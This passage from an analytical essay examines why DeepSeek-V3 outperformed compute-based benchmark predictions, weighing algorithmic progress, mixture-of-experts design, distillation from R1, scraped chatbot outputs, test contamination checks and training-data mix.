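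Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* (2025) reached a similar verdict from public data. It says that DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute, but that this should not count as "highly unusual", because the compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance had been falling by about 3 times a year. These numbers don't fit together well. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 1.6 in the five months between the two releases, whereas a tenfold fall in five months is a rate of about 250 times a year.

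Epoch AI's article on R1 reconciles them better. It attributes DeepSeek-V3's large lead over Llama 3 70B, which used about twice the compute, to architectural innovations that Llama lacks. But it also estimates that DeepSeek was about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic in compute efficiency. The GPQA Diamond scores are consistent with that lag, since the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 56%.

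So the disagreement is largely about which models to compare DeepSeek-V3 with. The reference models come from developers that published enough to estimate their compute, and DeepSeek-V3 was clearly ahead of their trend. Amodei was comparing it with the leading closed models, whose compute outsiders can't estimate. Relative to those models, DeepSeek-V3 could easily have been on trend or a little behind it.

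Scher divides algorithmic progress into two kinds. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best possible model due to better methods, while catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level falls. Catch-up may be faster because followers know the goal is reachable and can learn from published methods or the leader's outputs. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher found catch-up rates of 16- to 60-fold a year, depending on how he averaged them, and chose 20-fold as his estimate, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. DeepSeek was catching up in December 2024, so the catch-up rate is arguably the right one for it. Even a 60-fold rate adds only 14.5 points to the GPQA Diamond prediction, leaving a residual of 9 points.

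### Counting MoE gains twice

Combining the date correction with the gain from DeepSeek-V3's MoE design may not be valid. At the highest estimate, the design is worth 12 times the compute. Multiplying by 3.8 for the date gives a factor of 46, and the line fitted to dense models then predicts about 54%, only 3 points below the measured score.

Most of that agreement is probably false, because an MoE design is itself algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* lists MoE among the algorithmic improvements behind DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI also names three main innovations in the model, two of which, shared experts and a new way of balancing load between experts, refine the MoE design. A yearly rate estimated from leading models will include some gains of this kind, so multiplying the two factors counts them twice.

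The overlap is smaller if the date trend comes from dense models only. Among the 17 dense reference models, GPQA Diamond scores rose about 10 points a year at equal compute, and none of that rise can come from idle experts. A fit to these models predicts 40% for DeepSeek-V3 before any adjustment for its design. Adding an MoE gain of 5 to 12 times raises the prediction to between 48% and 52%, which leaves 5 to 9 points unexplained, about one prediction error or less. This is the strongest defensible case that the two effects explain most of the miss. It relies on MoE gains that researchers measured at far smaller scale and mostly published after 2024, and on a date trend whose 95% range just includes zero.

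## Testing data, distillation and contamination as explanations

A model's training data can raise its scores without adding to its training compute. Correcting for DeepSeek-V3's release date alone left 14 to 17 points of its GPQA Diamond lead unexplained, and the most generous allowance for both the date and its MoE design still left 5 to 9. The remaining points could have come from distillation, from test questions that leaked into the training text (contamination), or from better training text.

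Distillation from DeepSeek's R1 model probably explains a quarter to two-fifths of the lead on competition mathematics. Contamination probably explains little of the lead on GPQA Diamond. The influence of other companies' models is the hardest to measure, because only DeepSeek knows in detail what it trained on.

### Distillation from R1

DeepSeek turned the base model into an assistant with about 1.5 million example answers. For mathematics, competition programming and logic puzzles, it produced the examples with an internal version of R1. R1's answers were accurate, but they were too long, badly formatted and prone to overthinking, so DeepSeek didn't copy them directly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes these steps:

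1. DeepSeek trained a separate helper model for one subject, such as mathematics. It used two versions of each problem. One paired the problem with an ordinary answer, and the other paired it with R1's answer and an instruction to reflect and check the work.
2. It continued with reinforcement learning. After a few hundred steps, the helper model had picked up R1's habits of reflection and checking, even without the instruction.
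3. It sampled answers from the helper model, kept the good ones and trained V3 on them.

DeepSeek measured the effect of distillation on its previous model, V2.5, by comparing a version trained on short worked answers with one trained on answers from the helper models. The table also shows V3's scores and the predictions from the line fitted to the four earlier models in DeepSeek's own tests. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming contest problems that its maintainers keep adding to.

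| | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| V2.5 with short answers | 74.6% | 31.1% |
| V2.5 with distillation | 83.2% | 37.4% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 769 → 1,510 | 718 → 783 |
| V3 | 90.2% | 40.5% |
| Predicted for V3 from compute | 69.8% | 26.1% |

Distillation raised V2.5's score by 8.6 points on MATH-500 and 6.3 on LiveCodeBench. V3's residuals on these tests are 20.4 and 14.4 points, so if distillation helped V3 as much, it accounts for just over two-fifths of each residual.

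Distillation may have raised V3's MATH-500 score less than V2.5's because V3 was already closer to a perfect score. It removed about a third of V2.5's errors. If it also removed a third of V3's, V3 would have scored about 85% without it, and the gain would be 5 points, or a quarter of the residual. DeepSeek also limited the distillation in V3 to keep answers from growing too long.

DeepSeek published no such experiment for GPQA Diamond. If distillation removed the same share of errors there as on LiveCodeBench, 9%, it added about 4 points. At the MATH-500 share, the gain would be 21 points, more than the 16.5-point residual in DeepSeek's tests. The smaller figure is more plausible because the distilled data covered mathematics and code, not science. Zhang and colleagues also found that base models already score close to the capability boundary on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro but far below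 it on MATH Level 5, so post-training can raise knowledge scores less. Still, longer reasoning helps on GPQA Diamond, where R1 scored 71.5%.

The direct test would be to post-train V3's base model twice, with and without the R1 examples, and compare the GPQA Diamond scores. DeepSeek has released the base model's weights, so an outside group with enough chips could run this test.

### How much of the lead came before post-training

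V3's base model was not trained on the R1 examples, so its scores show what V3 could do without distillation. It scored 61.6% on MATH, compared with 49.0% for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. That 12.6-point lead is about three-quarters of the finished V3's 16.4-point lead over the finished Llama on MATH-500. In log-odds, which adjust for scores being capped at 100%, the share is closer to two-fifths. By either measure, a large part of the lead existed before post-training.

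In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained V3's base model with reinforcement learning and skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers. The longer version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports accuracy by difficulty. On MATH Level 5, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% during training.

The fitted line predicted 29% for a finished assistant with V3's compute, and the base model already scored 55%. The finished V3 scored 65% in Epoch AI's tests, so all post-training would account for only 10 of the 36 points between its score and the prediction. But DeepSeek's tests give higher scores than Epoch AI's, and by DeepSeek's standards the finished V3 probably solved about 77% of these problems, which would mean post-training added about 22 points. The reference models had post-training too, so the prediction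 already included part of that gain.

The base model had less of a lead on harder problems. Guo and colleagues report that, before reinforcement learning, it scored 15.6% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The finished Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same (16.0%), and the finished Qwen2.5 72B scored higher (23.3%). The finished V3 scored 39.2%, so its lead on this test came mostly from post-training.

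Distillation also can't explain how V3's base model came within about 1% of Llama 3.1 405B at predicting the Pile, with less than a tenth of the training compute. The Pile is an imperfect test of general ability. It contains a lot of code and scientific writing, which favours developers who train on such text, and it has been public since 2020, so either model may have trained on parts of it.

If the near-tie in loss is taken at face value, V3's advantage has two parts. V3 reached about the same loss as Llama with far less compute, which a more efficient design could explain. It also scored 12.6 points higher on MATH at that loss, which general efficiency doesn't explain. Something in the training text or method must have helped with mathematics in particular.

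### Outputs from other companies' models

DeepSeek could also have learned from competitors' models, either on purpose or by collecting web pages that contained those models' answers. According to GMT8 Press, reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek may have used their models' outputs to train R1. That allegation concerned R1, not V3. DeepSeek's technical report names only the company's own R1 and V2.5 as generators of V3's example answers.

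After *Nature*'s reviewers commented on its R1 paper, DeepSeek clarified what kinds of data it had used, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In the paper's supplement, DeepSeek states that V3's base model trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It adds that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the base model may have indirectly acquired knowledge from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denies intentionally adding OpenAI's outputs during the "cooldown" phase, presumably the last part of pretraining, when it made smaller adjustments to the parameters.

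Outsiders can't check any of this. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes another DeepSeek statement mentioning proprietary datasets licensed from other companies. That fits poorly with "only web pages and e-books", unless the licensed data were e-books or went into other models. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* calls the training data disclosure opaque.

Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* suggests that scraped chatbot answers may be part of the reason V3's base model was a good guesser. The article links this to R1's success, since reinforcement learning works best when the model can already guess well. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told the magazine that if the right answer is among a model's 15 most likely, training can move it to the top.

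There are reasons to doubt that these answers explain much of V3's residual:

- Other developers were crawling the same web. Chatbot answers helped V3 beat the trend only if it saw more of them than the reference models did, which is likely for models from 2023 but less so for those from mid-2024.
- V3 scored higher than the likely teacher. In DeepSeek's tests it beat GPT-4o by 9 points on GPQA Diamond and by 16 on MATH-500. A student model can overtake its teacher, but the teacher's answers alone wouldn't usually take it that far.
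- DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the cutoff for the base model's knowledge. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, that September, so their outputs can't have been in the pretraining text if the date is right.

OpenAI could test the allegation of deliberate copying against its records, which would show whether accounts linked to DeepSeek had collected answers in bulk. The records would not cover answers that DeepSeek picked up from the open web.

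### Counting a teacher's compute

Distillation is a problem for any forecast from compute, because the student's training compute doesn't include the compute used for the teacher. An analyst could add the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, to train the teacher, or both.

For R1 the additions are tiny. Suppose that all 1.5 million examples came from R1 at 6,000 tokens each, which is about the average length of the mathematics examples DeepSeek later used to train R1. Suppose also that DeepSeek generated ten answers for every one it kept. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, or 74 billion, so the total is

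1.5 million × 10 × 6,000 × 74 billion = 6.7 × 10²¹ FLOP,

or 0.2% of V3's active count.

Training R1 cost more. DeepSeek reports 147,000 GPU-hours in all, of which 101,000 went to R1-Zero, the version that skipped the example answers. At the speed of V3's pretraining, 147,000 hours comes to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 5.5% of V3's count. Adding it would raise the GPQA Diamond prediction by a quarter of a point. (DeepSeek built the released R1 on V3's base model, so the pretraining compute is already in the count if the internal version had the same base.)

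The fitted lines can't account for the effect of distillation. It raised V2.5's MATH-500 score by 8.6 points, although R1's training after pretraining used only about a tenth of the 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP counted for V2.5. On lines that rise about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain that large would take more than six times the compute.

Including an outside teacher's training compute could change V3's count much more. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. Adding all of it to V3's count gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and raises the GPQA Diamond prediction from 34% to 43%, which would cut the residual to 14 points. Counting all of GPT-4's compute is an extreme assumption for a model whose training data included some chatbot answers from web pages. Making the same adjustment for the reference models would also raise many of their counts, so V3's residual would shrink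 by less.

Ho and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress. They want to relate capability to the compute of the final training run, and distillation or large amounts of synthetic data would add compute used outside that run. A forecaster who applied that rule strictly would have made no prediction for V3, since DeepSeek disclosed the distillation at release.

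### Test questions in the training text

A model that has seen a test question and its answer can score well without being able to solve the problem. DeepSeek tried to prevent this by removing any text that shared a run of ten consecutive tokens (a 10-gram) with a test question or its reference solution. In mathematics alone, this filter removed about six million texts.

A filter of this kind can remove harmless texts and miss contaminated ones. "Find the sum of all positive integers n such that" is ten words long and appears in many harmless problems, so some of the six million texts probably had nothing to do with the tests. The filter also misses paraphrases. If a test asks how fast a ball is moving "after it rolls for two seconds down a ramp four metres long", a forum post about "a four-metre ramp that takes a ball two seconds" describes the same problem without sharing ten words in a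 row. DeepSeek acknowledges this and warns that benchmarks released before 2024 may be contaminated. MATH and GPQA were both released before then.

METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) checked GPQA directly. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran V3, GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of questions:

- the public GPQA Diamond questions,
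- the same questions after OpenAI's o1 had paraphrased them,
- 18 questions that GPQA's creators had picked at random and never published.

Each model answered every question four times. A model that had memorised the public questions should do worse on the paraphrased and unpublished ones. V3 scored about the same on the paraphrases and around 10% better on the unpublished questions. Claude and GPT-4o followed the same pattern, so the unpublished questions are probably a little easier. V3 stayed level with Claude and ahead of GPT-4o on all three sets, and METR concluded that contamination was unlikely to have affected the GPQA results.

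The check is good enough to rule out contamination as the whole explanation. If V3's real ability were the 34% that its compute predicts, it should have answered about 6 of the 18 unpublished questions correctly. A score 10% above its public one means 11 or 12 correct answers. A model with 34% ability would get 11 or more right about one time in 60, and 12 or more about one time in 200. If the unpublished questions were easier, these odds would be somewhat less extreme.

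With 18 questions, the standard error is about 12 points, so METR would probably have missed a score inflation of 5 or 10 points. The paraphrased set is larger but is a weaker test, because a model that has learned the answer to a question may recognise the question when it is reworded.

METR also suggests that its result makes contamination less likely on other benchmarks, but that inference is harder to apply to MATH. American competition problems and their solutions have circulated online for years, while GPQA's creators wrote new questions. Contamination is still most plausible on MATH Level 5, for both the reference models and V3.

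To look for inflated mathematics scores, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models released after the AIME 2025 problems became public did better on them than their MATH-500 scores would predict. Among 90 models, the difference was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The test can't rule out inflated scores on MATH-500 itself, because every model in it came out after the MATH-500 problems were public.

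### Questions newer than the training data

Questions written after a model's training data ends give cleaner evidence. The table compares V3 with lines fitted to the same four earlier models, using results from DeepSeek's tests. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad.

| Test | Questions date from | Predicted | Measured | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2021 or earlier | 69.8% | 90.2% | +20.4 |
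| AIME 2024 | Early 2024 | 15.3% | 39.2% | +23.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | August to November 2024 | 26.1% | 40.5% | +14.4 |
| CNMO 2024 | After July 2024 | 8.8% | 43.2% | +34.4 |

If contamination had produced the lead, the residuals should shrink on the last two tests, which are newer than the base model's July 2024 cutoff. The LiveCodeBench residual is the smallest, but it isn't directly comparable with the others because LiveCodeBench tests programming. The CNMO residual is the largest. The contest's language doesn't explain this, because Qwen2.5 72B, also from a Chinese developer, scored only 15.9%. However, one year's contest has few problems, and a trend line fitted to four models is weak.

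The base models' LiveCodeBench results are the cleanest, since neither contamination nor distillation could easily have affected them. On problems from August to November 2024, V3's base model solved 19.4%, Llama 3.1 405B's 15.5%, Qwen2.5 72B's 12.9% and DeepSeek-V2's 11.6%. A line through the other three models' results predicts 12.6% for V3, so V3 solved about 50% more problems than expected.

One later result fits contamination better. When DeepSeek extended the LiveCodeBench period to January 2025 for its R1 paper, V3's score fell from 40.5% to 36.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 36.3% to 38.9%. V3's post-training, which came after the base model's cutoff, could have included some of the autumn problems. But the newer problems could also have been harder for V3, and DeepSeek changed its test settings between the two papers, so the drop is only weak evidence of contamination.

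METR also tested V3 on multi-step computer tasks, most of which it keeps private. V3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts about 30 minutes, which was on a par with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and better than GPT-4o. V3 and that Claude model also have nearly equal GPQA Diamond scores in Epoch AI's tests, so they perform about equally on both the private tasks and the public benchmark. V3 did worse on METR's set of AI research tasks, performing about as well as the older Claude 3 Opus. METR suspects that DeepSeek had done little post-training for this kind of work, and METR spent less effort on getting good results from V3 than from other models.

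### More mathematics and code in the text

Between V2 and V3, DeepSeek increased the share of mathematics and code in its pretraining text, added more languages and removed more repeated material. It has not published the shares. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* describes the mathematics and code content as substantial and says it exposed the base model to a large amount of worked reasoning.

MATH scores rose 18 points from V2's base model to V3's, from 43.4% to 61.6%. Some of that came from other changes. DeepSeek tested two of its new training methods separately on models about the size of V2, keeping the text the same:

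| Change | Bits per byte on the Pile | MATH | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting two tokens ahead as well as one | 0.658 → 0.657 | +1.2 | +9.2 |
| New way of balancing load between experts | 0.656 → 0.652 | +2.4 | +6.1 |

Both methods raised benchmark scores while barely changing the loss, so a model can score higher on a test than its loss predicts for reasons other than the choice of training text. On HumanEval, a coding test, the two gains add up to 15 of the 22 points by which V3's base model beats V2's, although the test has only 164 problems, so a few points could be chance. On MATH, they add up to less than 4 of the 18 points. V3 used a little over three times V2's compute, which should add about 5 more, based on the slope fitted to MATH Level 5. The new training text is the obvious candidate to explain the remaining 9 or so.

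One of the test models in the same experiments was nearly the same size as V2 but was trained on only 0.58 trillion tokens, a fourteenth of V2's 8.1 trillion.

| Test | V2's base model | Test model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 43.3% | 40.2% | −3.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 43.4% | 37.2% | −6.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 78.4% | 68.3% | −10.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.6% | 70.7% | −10.9 |
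| NaturalQuestions (facts) | 38.6% | 27.1% | −11.5 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 80.0% | 66.7% | −13.3 |

The test model was trained on a fourteenth as much text as V2. It came close to V2 on code and competition mathematics but fell well short on factual recall. Training text richer in mathematics and code would produce this pattern, but the GSM8K result doesn't fit. Facts may also take more text to learn than skills do, and DeepSeek doesn't state which text the test model used.

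A developer could settle whether the change in training data explains the scores by training the same model design twice with equal compute, once on the old mix of text and once on the new one. DeepSeek hasn't released V3's training text, so only DeepSeek could run this experiment with it.
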